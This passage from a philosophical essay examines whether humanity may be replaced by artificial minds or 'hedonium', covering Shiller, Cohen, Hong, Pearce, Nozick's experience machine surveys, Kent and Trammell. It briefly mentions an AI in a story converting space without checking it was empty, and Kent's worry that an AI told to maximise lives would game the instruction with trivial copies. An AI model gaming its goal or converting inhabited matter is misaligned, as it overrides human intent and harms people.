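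He also separates two complaints that people often confuse, that somebody might kill us and take what is ours, and that somebody might fill the rest of the universe with things we consider worthless. Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable matter into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste even if everyone on Earth were safe. But he doesn't regard distant galaxies as ours, so someone who uses them badly is more like a rival settler than an invader. The people in Emma's story could therefore object to the wave when it reaches them, but might have no similar complaint about what it does to a star with nobody near it.

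## Replacement without killing: Shiller's artificial successors and the conversion of empty space

Anna's strongest complaint about the wave is that it kills her. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should make way for artificial creatures with better lives. His proposal doesn't require anyone to die early. People now alive would live out their lives and have few or no children, and the resources that later humans would have used would go to the artificial creatures.

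### The case for stepping aside

Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, so that they could fall in love, write novels about self-doubt and appreciate a mathematical theorem. Shiller also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our defects. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not these made them happy, so people grow old and ill, want things they can't have, and treat each other cruelly. We would not have to build these defects into artificial creatures.

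These creatures would be very different from the reward circuitry that Bostrom imagined. An objective list theorist could agree that their lives were better than ours, because they would have knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure. Shiller's argument favours hedonium only if hedonism about well-being is true, because the best life anyone could design would then be the one with the most pleasure.

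Shiller's main premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we ought to make later generations much better off when we can do so at relatively little sacrifice to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those later beings are. The land, energy and raw materials that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives. Shiller concludes that once we can design such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources. He compares this to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller doesn't think it matters whether the better-off successor is biological or artificial.

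Shiller does not want anyone to bring about this replacement by force, and he doesn't ask anyone to kill themselves. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, or a last generation could raise artificial children instead of human ones. He sees no reason why the last humans should be lonely, since they would have each other and these children for company. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do any of this, and allows that people may have a right to have natural children.

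But if people remain free to have children, some will. Suppose only one in a thousand of eight billion people do. If the numbers of those eight million doubled every generation, there would be about eight billion people again after ten generations. Shiller could reply that he is describing what it would be good for humanity to do, not predicting that it will. Still, without force, almost everybody in every generation would have to agree to extinction.

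Shiller adds that it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, partly because wild animals suffer so much. His assurances about force and suicide concern people, so it is unclear whether Emma's cat, River, would be allowed to die of old age.

### From not harming the future to improving it

Shiller defends his principle by comparing it with one that more people already accept, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. Under this principle, we should not improve our own well-being if doing so harms future generations far more than it benefits us, even if our choice changes which people will exist. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for economic gain, even though the people who suffer would otherwise never have existed. Shiller finds no reason to accept this principle and reject his own.

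Shiller doubts that it matters morally whether people make the future worse by damaging it or only allow it to be worse by failing to improve it. He thinks this distinction seems to matter because people confuse it with the distinction between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions.

The view that we must not lower people's well-being but don't have to raise it makes sense when the same people exist either way. But as Parfit pointed out in his non-identity problem, choices about the distant future often decide who will live in it, so there is nobody in particular whose well-being goes up or down. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) gives an example. If we conserve our resources, people today and a later population both have a well-being of 100. If we exploit them, people today have 110 and a different later population has 50. We could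 describe conservation as sparing the future a loss of 50, or as giving up 10 ourselves to give the future an extra 50. Neither description is more accurate, because no later person would have 100 in one future and 50 in the other.

Shiller also points out that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future. If only the harms counted, we could hardly ever justify a policy, even one that did far more good than harm.

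This argument is strong, but it leaves out another way to accept one principle without the other. Exploiting the Earth might be wrong because it leaves later people with too little, not because it leaves them with less than we could have given them. Parents must not leave their children destitute, but they don't have to make them as rich as possible. If a decent human life is enough, a future full of people like Beth, at 80, is acceptable even if we could have had a future at 1,000. However, this view gives us no grounds to object to a choice that lowers future lives from 100 to 80, provided 80 is still enough, though most people would probably think something was wrong with that choice too. So Shiller has shown that we have some reason to prefer the better future, but he needs that reason to be strong enough to justify ending humanity.

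### Shiller's replies to his critics

Shiller accepts that imperfection may make lives better. Achievements mean more when people might have failed, and someone who always got what he wanted might be happy without having much of a life. But Shiller doubts that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate being solvent later. If some obstacles are good for a creature, its designers can include them, even a search for romantic love that usually fails because of the creature's own neurotic insecurities.

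One could also improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that evolution didn't make easy to fix, and that even perfected humans would need farmland and living space. This may be right about efficiency, but it ignores who benefits. Medicine that gave Anna another thirty healthy years would benefit her, whereas using the same resources to create a new mind with a better life would still leave her to die at eighty.

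Finally, humans might be worth keeping because they add variety to the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks designers could create far more variety than exists among humans, who have similar bodies and interests. He also doubts it is fair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more varied. If the species still has some value of its own, he is willing to keep a token number of people in small communities.

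### Who can complain

The example below adds Shiller's proposal to the earlier case of Anna and Beth. The example assumes that the new mind does not need the resources Anna uses during her lifetime.

| | Humans continue | The wave kills Anna | Shiller's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, from now on | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Beth | 80 | never exists | never exists |
| New mind | never exists | 1,000 | 1,000 |
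| **Total** | **130** | **1,000** | **1,050** |

A total utilitarian counts sparing Anna as a modest improvement, from 1,000 to 1,050, though Anna would otherwise lose everything she had left.

She might still lose something. If 20 of her 50 units would come from bringing up Beth, she will have only 30 unless raising an artificial child is just as good for her. Jonas wants to see his sons grow up, and he will. If he also wants grandchildren, he will be disappointed, and if Pitcher is right about posthumous harm, the end of his family could be a misfortune for him even if it comes after his death. These complaints are reasonable, and Shiller's principle allows for them because it applies only if existing people lose comparatively little. They would matter less if most people came to prefer artificial children.

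It is harder to complain on Beth's behalf. On some comparativist views, never existing is worse for her by 80. But if that gave her a complaint against Anna, the new mind would have a complaint worth 1,000 against anyone who decided not to create it. Appealing to the interests of the never-born therefore gives opponents of replacement little support.

If existing is never better or worse for someone than not existing, and Anna really keeps her 50, then Shiller's proposal is better for nobody and worse for nobody. Under the person-affecting restriction, neither future can then be better than the other. Hong shows that they can't be equally good either. If they were, raising the new mind from 1,000 to 100,000 would make its future better than the human one. But that richer future would still be better *for nobody* than the human one, so the restriction rules this out. The two futures must therefore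 be incomparable. Someone who holds this view can decline to replace humanity, but can't say that replacing it would make things worse.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. One reason is that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. Another is that it may have a special relation to us.

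Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he could have destroyed the statue and used the same rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, he should have left *David* alone. Similarly, a family with a slow, arthritic old dog has reason not to exchange her for a livelier puppy. Emma already thinks this way about River, who is her favourite even in paradise.

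Cohen applied the idea to humanity. He thought we have reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain kind of value, and a further reason because "they are us". He would not have wanted to remove all our bad features, even if genetic engineering could eliminate envy, because he thought they help make us the particular creatures we cherish. Shiller treats many of the same defects as reasons to replace humans with artificial successors.

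It is less clear that Cohen's bias protects anyone from Shiller's proposal, which doesn't destroy any existing person. Pugh and colleagues note that particular humans exist now, while future humans do not. In his review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Ralf Bader writes that Cohen was happy to include future things as well. But Bader takes the bias to cover only things that will exist whichever option we choose, which excludes Beth. To resist Shiller, Cohen would have to say that *humanity* already exists and can outlive its members, as an Oxford college outlives its fellows. That seems fair, since our languages and traditions exist now and might end with us.

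The bias is also limited because, as Bader explains, Cohen's view is that we should replace a thing if the gain in value exceeds the extra weight it gets for already existing. Suppose the human future is worth 130 and gets an extra 200. Cohen's bias would then favour it over a replacement worth 300, but not over the new mind at 1,000. Bader adds that the replacement would get its own extra weight as soon as it existed, so people who had rightly dreaded the change might have to be glad of it afterwards. He thinks it would be better to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to give them extra weight.

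Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not just about the value in them, but doubts that this alone is a reason to preserve them. Nobody has reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one could replace it. Nebel thinks we should preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake when surviving is good *for them*. This explains well why we should not replace Anna. The same reasoning would apply to humanity if things can go well or badly for a species, as Nebel is inclined to believe they can for ecosystems and friendships. Shiller's proposal would then be bad for humanity itself. But few people would feel very sorry for a friendship that ended without leaving either friend worse off.

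*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that our judgements about Cohen's examples don't favour his view over ordinary theories of value, though the paper offers a different case that may.

A gradual succession might preserve more of humanity than the word "extinction" suggests. Cohen accepted that his college, All Souls, could change without ceasing to be what it was. Pugh and colleagues observe that it has added buildings, plumbing and electricity over the centuries, and that such changes can respect what was already there. *Eigenism* (2026) similarly asks how new digital minds would relate to the pattern that already exists, and recommends integrating them into human society instead of creating a vast population of strangers. If Anna brought up an artificial child who spoke her language and remembered her, more of what she cared about would continue than if a probe turned the Earth into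 hedonium. That could be good for Anna, who would have somebody to love, but it wouldn't benefit Beth.

*Eigenism* also holds that individuals matter most to a community when they bring something irreplaceable. This seems a risky defence of humanity, because if digital minds could one day supply whatever Anna brings, she would have less claim to stay, even though her life would be worth just as much to her.

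### A share for humanity

Hong wants to defend humanity by appealing only to well-being. He assumes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten artificial minds, or "supers", each with 100 times as much well-being. In a world of 100 humans, someone could replace the humans one at a time, each with ten supers, until only supers were left. If every replacement makes the world better, the world without humans is the best in the sequence.

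Total and average utilitarianism both count each replacement as an improvement. So does prioritarianism, even in a version where well-being above the human maximum adds nothing, because ten lives at the maximum are still worth more than one.

Hong's alternative is Group Prioritarianism, which gives priority to worse-off *groups*. To find the value of an outcome, we add up the well-being in each group, apply a function *g* to each total, and then add the results:

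value = g(well-being of supers) + g(well-being of humans)

The function *g* rises more and more slowly as well-being increases, so once the supers have an enormous amount of well-being, a small gain for humans can be worth more than a large gain for supers.

One of Hong's examples is a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping centre. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being a year each, a total of 500. The shopping centre would give 1,000 people an extra unit each, a total of 1,000, but wipe out the bears. Many people would choose the reserve. Hong thinks this may be because leaving the bears with nothing is unfair to them as a group, rather than because variety has value of its own.

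The share that humans should get depends heavily on *g*. Suppose *g* is the square root. If humans have x per cent of the universe's resources, and supers get 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources, the value is √x + √(1,000 × (100 − x)). This is highest when x is about 0.1, so humans should get about a thousandth of the universe. If *g* is the natural logarithm, humans should get half. The supers' greater efficiency then doesn't affect the split, because multiplying their well-being by 1,000 adds the same amount to the value whatever their share.

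With the square root, the theory also gives only a slight reason to keep humans at all. The best division has a value of about 316.4, and giving everything to the supers lowers this by 0.05 per cent, to about 316.2.

Another difficulty for Hong's theory is how to divide individuals into groups. If each individual is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and supers form a single group, it becomes something like total utilitarianism. Either way, the supers get everything. Hong doesn't offer a full theory of which groups matter, but he suggests that they are often those that help explain large differences in well-being, which would separate humans from supers.

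He also denies that creating a new group makes the world better, since otherwise someone could improve the world by mildly oppressing bald people until they counted as a separate group. He holds instead that worlds containing different groups are incomparable. His theory therefore implies that replacing humanity is worse than sharing the universe with supers, but not that it is worse than never creating them. So the theory could give us a reason to protect humans once supers existed, but not a reason to refuse to build supers.

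The theory doesn't protect particular people either. If someone killed Anna and replaced her with an equally happy human, the human total would not change. Beth might be born as part of humanity's share, but any other child with a life worth 80 would contribute just as much to it.

### Converting only empty space

If humans need only a small share, the obvious compromise is to leave them theirs and convert the rest. In an essay excerpted by Qualia Computing, the philosopher David Pearce describes a shockwave that spreads outside the biosphere, or outside the region where our descendants live. That region would be a tiny island in a universe of utilitronium. Its inhabitants would feel "gradients of intelligent bliss", meaning that all their experiences would be wonderful but some would be better than others. Pearce calls the compromise theoretically inelegant but effective in practice. He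 expects that most people would be indifferent if someone converted an anonymous rock on the far side of the Moon.

He is probably right about the rock. If the wave in Emma's story had stopped well short of the Sun, her parents could have put the calendars back up. She would have lost some stars from the night sky, a real but small loss. People who share Cohen's bias might also object to the destruction of beautiful planets that nobody has visited. And somebody would need to check that the space was empty, which the AI in "Friendship is Optimal" did not do.

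The island would need reliable protection too. Pearce doubts that uniform bliss is compatible with intelligence, because an intelligent mind has to respond differently to better and worse things. If so, hedonium would never decide to take the island, but it also couldn't defend the border. The people inside would depend on the machines that spread hedonium to protect them.

A total utilitarian would still want to convert the Milky Way, which Bostrom's compromise would preserve. Häggström suggests that defending the preserve because it sacrifices only a tiny fraction of the possible value may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. The comparison seems unfair, since a murder victim loses his life, while leaving the Milky Way unconverted takes nothing from anyone who exists. But a total utilitarian doesn't regard that difference as important in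 itself, so one with the power to refuse the compromise is unlikely to accept it.

Negative utilitarians have much less reason to object. In an interview published by HedWeb in 2025, Pearce, himself a negative utilitarian, points out that his view does not oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation with a shockwave. If nobody there suffers, there is nothing to fix. For the same reason, a negative utilitarian has no direct reason to convert lifeless rock.

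### People who might have settled there

Space that is empty now may later be inhabited. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that very advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people in the part of the universe we can reach, so every year of delay means that many lives worth living never happen. If the wave converts that space first, those people never exist.

Suppose Anna's descendants would have reached Alpha Centauri in a thousand years, and one of them, Noor, would have had a life worth 80. Noor is in the same position as Beth, so any complaint on her behalf is weak. The loss of Noor can still matter to Anna if she hoped her family would reach the stars.

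People born later inside the preserve have a better case. If it becomes crowded and poor, they will live with the consequences of a bargain somebody else made. They may not be able to say that the bargain left them worse off, because without it different people would have been born. But the Future Nonmaleficence Principle covers this situation. It would be wrong for people today to give away nearly every star for a small benefit to themselves if this left later generations with much worse lives.

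That protection works only if the new minds don't count as future generations. Shiller thinks they should count, in which case their bliss could outweigh any amount of crowding in the preserve. Someone who wants to protect later humans has to argue, as Hong does, that humans have a separate claim to a share, or that people who will live in the preserve are owed enough for a decent life, however happy the hedonium is.

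How much space is enough depends on how fast the population grows. At 1 per cent a year, it would be 100 billion times larger after about 2,550 years, which is roughly one present-day human population for every star in the Milky Way. But light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so people would have to limit their numbers long before they reached the edge of a preserve that size, and they would have little reason to resent the border. If the preserve ended just beyond Pluto, they might reach the border within a few centuries.

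## Nozick's experience machine: whether optimised experience is all that is worth having

Converting empty space kills nobody, but there is little point in it unless the result is worth having. The new mind's 1,000 units of good life in the table are so far only an assumption. If pleasure is all that makes a life go well, a mind that feels only bliss deserves that score. The best-known argument against this view of pleasure comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 whether people would spend their lives in a machine that gave them any experience they wanted.

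In Nozick's example, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Once inside, you don't know you are there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a version from 1989 in which the choice is for life, and friendly beings from another galaxy offer machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people.

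### Why Nozick would refuse

Nozick gave three reasons not to enter the machine. People want to *do* things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine would confine them to a human-made world, which he said offers "no actual contact with any deeper reality" (quoted in Wheatley, 2020, *Robert Nozick's Experience Machine*).

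If Anna plugged into the experience machine, she could have the experience of bringing up Beth. She would see a child learn to walk and feel proud of her, but there would be no child.

Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the first one lacks. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* describes a transformation machine, which would turn you into any kind of person you liked, and a result machine, which would bring about whatever your imagined actions would have achieved in reality. Nozick still thought something was missing, because people want to live their own lives, not have a machine do it for them.

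If the machine delivers the pleasure, hedonists can't say that anything is missing. The case against them is easiest to assess in steps. The first two steps below follow *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018).

1. Even when told to ignore their duties to others, the vast majority of reasonable people would rather live in reality than in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
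3. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. If it is, two lives that feel exactly the same can differ in how good they are for the people who live them, so hedonism is false.

The third step is weaker than it looks. Most people also want money, but it doesn't follow that money is good in itself. Most of the recent dispute, though, is about the first two steps, which psychologists and philosophers can test by asking people.

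### Asking people who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question in 2010. He asked students to imagine an official telling them that their whole lives so far had taken place in an experience machine, and offering to unplug them. Each version of the story went to 24 students. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent said they would stay in the machine, according to Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). When it meant being a millionaire in Monaco, 50 per cent said they would stay.

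The prison result mainly shows that people don't want to go to prison. The Monaco result is more interesting, because the real life on offer sounds at least as pleasant as most people's. De Brigard explained it by status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever one already has. If that bias makes people stay in the machine when they start inside it, it may also explain why they stay out when they start outside. But there were only 24 students, so 50 per cent is 12 people, and three or four different answers would have changed the result considerably.

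Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. Of 79 students, 16 per cent would plug into Nozick's original machine, but about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the example rules out, such as fear that the machine would malfunction. Weijers then asked 82 students about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must choose permanently between the two, and 55 per cent thought the machine would be better for him. Weijers concluded that this fairer test gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

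Rowland noticed that someone who values reality might still choose the machine for Boris, because they value pleasure more and his life inside would be much more enjoyable. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

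The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This probably made little difference, since Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said it didn't matter. A better objection is that Boris loses no pleasure by living in reality. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should therefore choose reality for him, because there is a 5 per cent chance that it is worth having. So Rowland's result shows that few people are certain reality is worthless, but it can't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

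Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves them at home with their families, still perceiving the world around them. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent to 53 per cent. Many of those who refuse the machine therefore seem to have no objection to artificial pleasure, as long as they can keep the rest of their lives.

People who refuse the experience machine may mainly object to losing other people. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), 42 per cent of 140 Americans surveyed online said that accepting a place in a machine would be best for them. Weijers gave another 101 people a version in which the only change to reality was that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of this group would accept.

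Roughly the same offer attracted 16, 29 and 42 per cent of people in different studies, so the wording and the choice of participants matter a great deal. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople across versions, and that those who chose reality were about as likely to misread the example. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that risk aversion also affects people's choices, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

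The studies seriously weaken the first step of the argument, because people refuse the machine far less often than Nozick's readers assumed. But they don't save hedonism. If only experience mattered, it would make no difference to Boris which of two equally happy lives he lived, and hardly anybody believes that. A survey can show whether people would want Boris to live in reality, but not whether he would be *better off* there.

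### Hedonium has no false beliefs

Much of our discomfort with the experience machine comes from the fact that it deceives people. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy because he thinks his family and colleagues love him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. We feel sorry for him because he is wrong about the things he cares about most. But a mind that consists only of pleasure has no beliefs to be wrong about and no family to betray it.

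Nozick's complaint about reality therefore loses some of its force against hedonium, because the new mind has no illusion of being in contact with reality. His other complaints apply even more strongly. Anna at least seems to herself to be doing things in the machine, and she was once a particular kind of person. The new mind doesn't even seem to itself to be doing anything, and it could never have been kind or brave.

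But the new mind never had the things its life lacks. Anna would give up a daughter to enter the machine, whereas the new mind gives up nothing and would not miss anything. This gives a hedonist only limited help. Nagel's contented man with a brain injury doesn't miss his old life either, and we think he has suffered a misfortune because of what he used to be. The new mind has no better past, so a fairer comparison is with a jellyfish, if jellyfish can feel pleasure. We don't pity jellyfish for having no friends, but if we made an extremely happy jellyfish, few of us would think we had created the best of all possible lives.

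Only one of the studies concerns anything close to hedonium. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual world, and asked students at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being connected to one. Only 5.3 per cent agreed that this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some may have imagined the bliss as boring or found it disgusting, although by definition it would be neither to those who felt it. The question was also about whether the future would be good, not whether the lives would be good for those who lived them, so someone could think that each connected mind was doing very well and still reject that future as a terrible waste of a universe.

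### Pleasure that lasts a moment

The new mind has a single row in the table, but it may not be a single individual. If it has no memory and expects nothing, little connects the bliss it feels at noon with the bliss a second later. On Parfit's view of survival, we might do better to count it as a million brief minds, each with a thousandth of a unit.

The total would still be 1,000, so a total utilitarian would be indifferent, even though nobody would receive anything close to 1,000. If a critical-level utilitarian subtracts 10 for each of a million minds, the total falls to −9,999,000, and they would have to call the conversion a catastrophe even though nobody's feelings have changed. They could avoid this by counting everything that happens in one piece of hardware as one life, but then the value of the bliss would depend on where the machine's casing ended.

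A pleasure that nobody feels is hard to make sense of, so each pleasure presumably has a subject of some kind, even if that subject lasts no longer than the pleasure. Hedonists can say that the pleasure is good for that subject in the absolute sense. They would find it awkward to require that the subject also have a past or a future, because if pleasant experience is the only thing that is good for anyone, it is unclear why either should be needed. Objective list theorists can require this more easily, since nobody can finish a novel or keep a friend in one second.

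Experience without a continuing subject can probably be good for someone, but only in a very weak sense. When we do something for someone's sake, we can imagine them being pleased about it tomorrow. It would be odd to create a trillion momentary minds for *their* sake, since none of them was waiting to exist or will be there afterwards to have been helped. Anyone who still wants to create them probably cares more about the pleasure itself than about whoever has it.

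### Scoring the new mind

Suppose that the new mind is a single subject after all and that it has 1,000 units of pleasure. Its life would score quite differently under different theories of well-being. The limit of 40 in the table is invented.

| Theory of well-being | The new mind's score |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1,000 |
| Desire theory, if it wants each feeling while it has it | up to 1,000 |
| Desire theory, if it wants nothing | 0, or no score at all |
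| Objective list, adding up the goods | 1,000 |
| Objective list, with at most 40 for pleasure in any one life | 40 |
| Objective list, where pleasure counts only alongside other goods | 0 |

Desire theorists first have to decide whether the new mind wants anything. Some philosophers think a feeling is pleasant because the person having it wants it to continue. If they are right, the new mind gets what it wants for as long as it exists. Otherwise it may have no desires, in which case nothing is good or bad for it on a desire theory. Even if it does have desires, a desire theorist who agrees with Singer that satisfying a new desire only makes up for having created it would say that the mind gains nothing overall from having its desires satisfied.

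Desire theorists also can't say the machine is bad for everyone. They usually argue that plugging in is bad for most people because most people want to live in touch with reality. By the same reasoning, plugging in would be good for someone who wanted nothing except pleasant experiences. The 42 per cent in Weijers's survey may include a few people like that.

An objective list theory is less of a defence against hedonium than one might expect. If it counts friendship, knowledge and pleasure as good for people and simply adds them up, enough pleasure makes up for having no friends. Rowland thinks many people hold a view of this kind. On such a view, Beth might have some of all three goods and score only 80, while the new mind has only pleasure and scores 1,000.

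Limiting how much pleasure can contribute to one life lowers the new mind's well-being to 40, well below Beth's, but it doesn't limit the number of minds. Four of them would total 160, more than Anna and Beth's combined 130, so a total utilitarian with this theory of well-being would still convert the Earth if there were enough matter for four.

The version in the last row is the only one that makes hedonium worthless in any amount, and it is also the least believable. River presumably has no knowledge or achievements worth mentioning, yet she still seems better off asleep in a patch of sunlight than out in the rain. A more moderate version, in which pleasure counts for much less when a life contains nothing else, seems closer to the truth, but it would again allow large numbers of new minds to outweigh the people destroyed.

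### Whether meaning can be a feeling

One of Ozy's readers tried to answer this worry by proposing a universe filled with the best *and most meaningful* experience possible, felt continuously and forever. The reader knew that many people would call this nonsense because "that's not how meaning works", but wasn't sure they were right.

Another reader defended the idea by arguing that meaning is just another emotion, though perhaps a slightly unusual one, since it affects how significant our other feelings seem. If engineers can make a mind feel bliss, they can presumably also make the bliss feel profound. The reader thought we distrust artificial pleasure because the nearest thing we know is heroin, which ruins people's lives, and because the major religions have taught us for centuries to put family, work and country first. On this view, neither is a good guide to technology we can barely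 imagine.

The reader is right about the feeling of understanding, which someone could probably produce on purpose, since it can occur by accident. People sometimes wake from dreams convinced that they have understood something of great importance, and in the morning they can't say what it was, or they see that it wasn't important. The reader is also right that addiction and withdrawal are no reason to object to a pleasure that has neither.

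But the same dreams are a problem for the claim that meaning is *only* a feeling. The dreamer felt that something mattered and was wrong, which would be impossible if meaning were just the feeling. The claim also implies that a nurse's work loses its meaning on days when she is depressed and regains it when she takes a pill. It is more natural to say that her work was meaningful all along but she couldn't feel it.

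On the opposing view, a life has meaning because of what someone does and what she is related to. Emma, for example, says that River will still be her favourite Pokémon because she "knew her before". An engineer could give a mind the warm feeling of recognising an old friend, but the mind wouldn't have known anyone before, so the feeling would be mistaken. Nozick's result machine has the same limitation, since it could put the bad guys in jail but Emma wouldn't have caught them.

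A hedonist can accept all this and say that meaning, in this sense, isn't good for anybody unless they enjoy it. That is consistent, but a hedonist who says it can't also promise people a meaningful universe. At most, the new minds would have a pleasant sensation of significance. If they had no memory, language or beliefs, it is doubtful whether they could have even that, because a feeling of significance seems to have to be about something.

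A reader otherwise sympathetic to the wave also raised a practical worry. For all we know, the universe has some important purpose besides well-being (the reader doubted that it was a religious one), and minds that only feel happy would never discover it. This can't show that such a purpose exists, but it is a reason not to convert every mind that might look for one.

### The same bliss many times over

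A single best possible experience would presumably be the best one everywhere, so hedonium might consist of that same experience repeated. The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that if one such experience is worth 1,000, a billion of them must be worth 1,000 billion. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), he asks whether living the same life N times is worth N times as much as living it once.

Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and dying of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just enough time to scan them. Each can then have a good life as software, in a sealed computer with a rich simulated world that nobody outside ever sees. We could run N different people, or we could run Alice N times. Every run of Alice would be the same, down to the random numbers, and no copy would know about the others. We could run them all at once or one after another, and Kent sees little reason to prefer either.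 Copying Alice would probably be cheaper because it needs only one scan. If each life is worth V and values simply add up, both options are worth N × V, so we should copy Alice to save money.

Many people feel that repeating the same life many times would be a waste. The weaker form of this view, which Kent calls replication inferiority, is that N copies of Alice are worth less than N different people. The stronger form, replication futility, is that once Alice's life has taken place somewhere in the universe, extra copies add no value, even for her.

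Kent gives one argument for futility that doesn't depend on anyone's taste for variety. If what someone experiences depends only on how information is processed, it is hard to say how many times a computer is running Alice. If we split every wire in the machine lengthwise, we could describe it as one computer or as two computers doing the same thing side by side. It would be very strange if Alice got twice as much good under the second description. So perhaps any number of identical runs amount to one set of experiences in several locations.

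Kent also finds a universe with a billion Alices less interesting than one with a billion different people, and thinks it may be unjust to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. Neither point shows that a copy's life is less good *for the copy*. The complaint about justice depends on extra copies benefiting Alice, since otherwise she wouldn't be getting more than her share.

Whether copies count makes an enormous difference to conversion. If futility is true, a galaxy of identical minds at 1,000 each is worth 1,000 in total. Anna and Beth together are worth 130, so eight such families, all different, would be worth 1,040 and would outweigh the galaxy. If each copy is instead worth half as much as the one before, the galaxy's total (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on) stays below 2,000, and sixteen different families would outweigh it.

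The obvious way around this is to make every mind slightly different, perhaps by giving each its own shade of red to enjoy. Kent answers that if an exact copy adds no value, a copy that differs by one pixel can't add much. He warns that an artificial intelligence told to maximise the number of human lives might find the life that takes the fewest resources to run and run it everywhere. If it were told that exact copies don't count, it would make trivial variations, so someone would have to specify how different two lives must be, and nobody knows how to do that. Hedonium could still be valuable if its makers gave it thousands of truly different kinds of bliss, but it would no longer be uniform and would probably take more resources to run.

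The same reasoning has uncomfortable implications for animals and for suffering. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life, or one cow's, is really so different from another's. If similar lives count for less, the millionth hen in a shed might hardly count at all, though her pain is as bad for her as the first hen's was. Copies of suffering are even harder to dismiss. If a computer had already run an hour of agony, futility would imply that running it again does no further harm, yet few people would be willing to run it. They may be wrong, but anyone who uses futility against hedonium has to accept that implication too.

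### Many mediocre minds

Even if every copy counts in full, the wave might not produce the best possible experiences. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that each further improvement to an experience takes more resources than the last. Self-replicating robots trying to maximise total welfare would therefore do better to make the improvements that take few resources in many places than to perfect one planet before moving on to the next. This would leave the universe with a mix of mediocre experiences.

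Suppose, for example, that every mind needs 1 unit of resources just to exist, and a further p²/10,000 units to experience p units of pleasure. A mind with 1,000 units of pleasure then needs 101 units of resources, while a mind with 100 units of pleasure needs only 2.

| Pleasure of each mind | Cost of each mind | Minds from 101 units of resources | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101 | 1 | 1,000 |
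| 100 | 2 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 100 | 1,000 |

Given these resource requirements, 100 is the best level of pleasure to aim for in each mind, and a total utilitarian who aimed for perfect bliss instead would lose four fifths of the pleasure available. If minds needed no resources to exist, the total would keep rising as each mind's pleasure fell, and the best use of the galaxy would be a vast population whose members each felt barely any pleasure. This is close to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, but here it follows from the resources needed to produce pleasure.

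Trammell adds that limited time has the opposite effect. As the robots spread, each new territory adds less, so at some point it becomes worth going back to improve the planets they already have. Quality would then generally rise towards the maximum, though how far depends on the resources required, which nobody can estimate.

Shulman's hedonium is whatever yields the most pleasure per unit of energy, so the minds at 100 could be hedonium but the ecstatic one at 1,000 could not. People who picture the wave as a "very happy god" are imagining the most intense experience possible, but the most efficient one might be only slightly better than Beth's life.

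Trammell's argument also depends on the extra minds adding to the total. If Kent's stronger suspicion is right and the 50 minds at 100 are identical, together they are worth only 100, and the single mind at 1,000 is the better choice. Someone planning a shockwave would need to know whether identical copies add value before deciding what to make.
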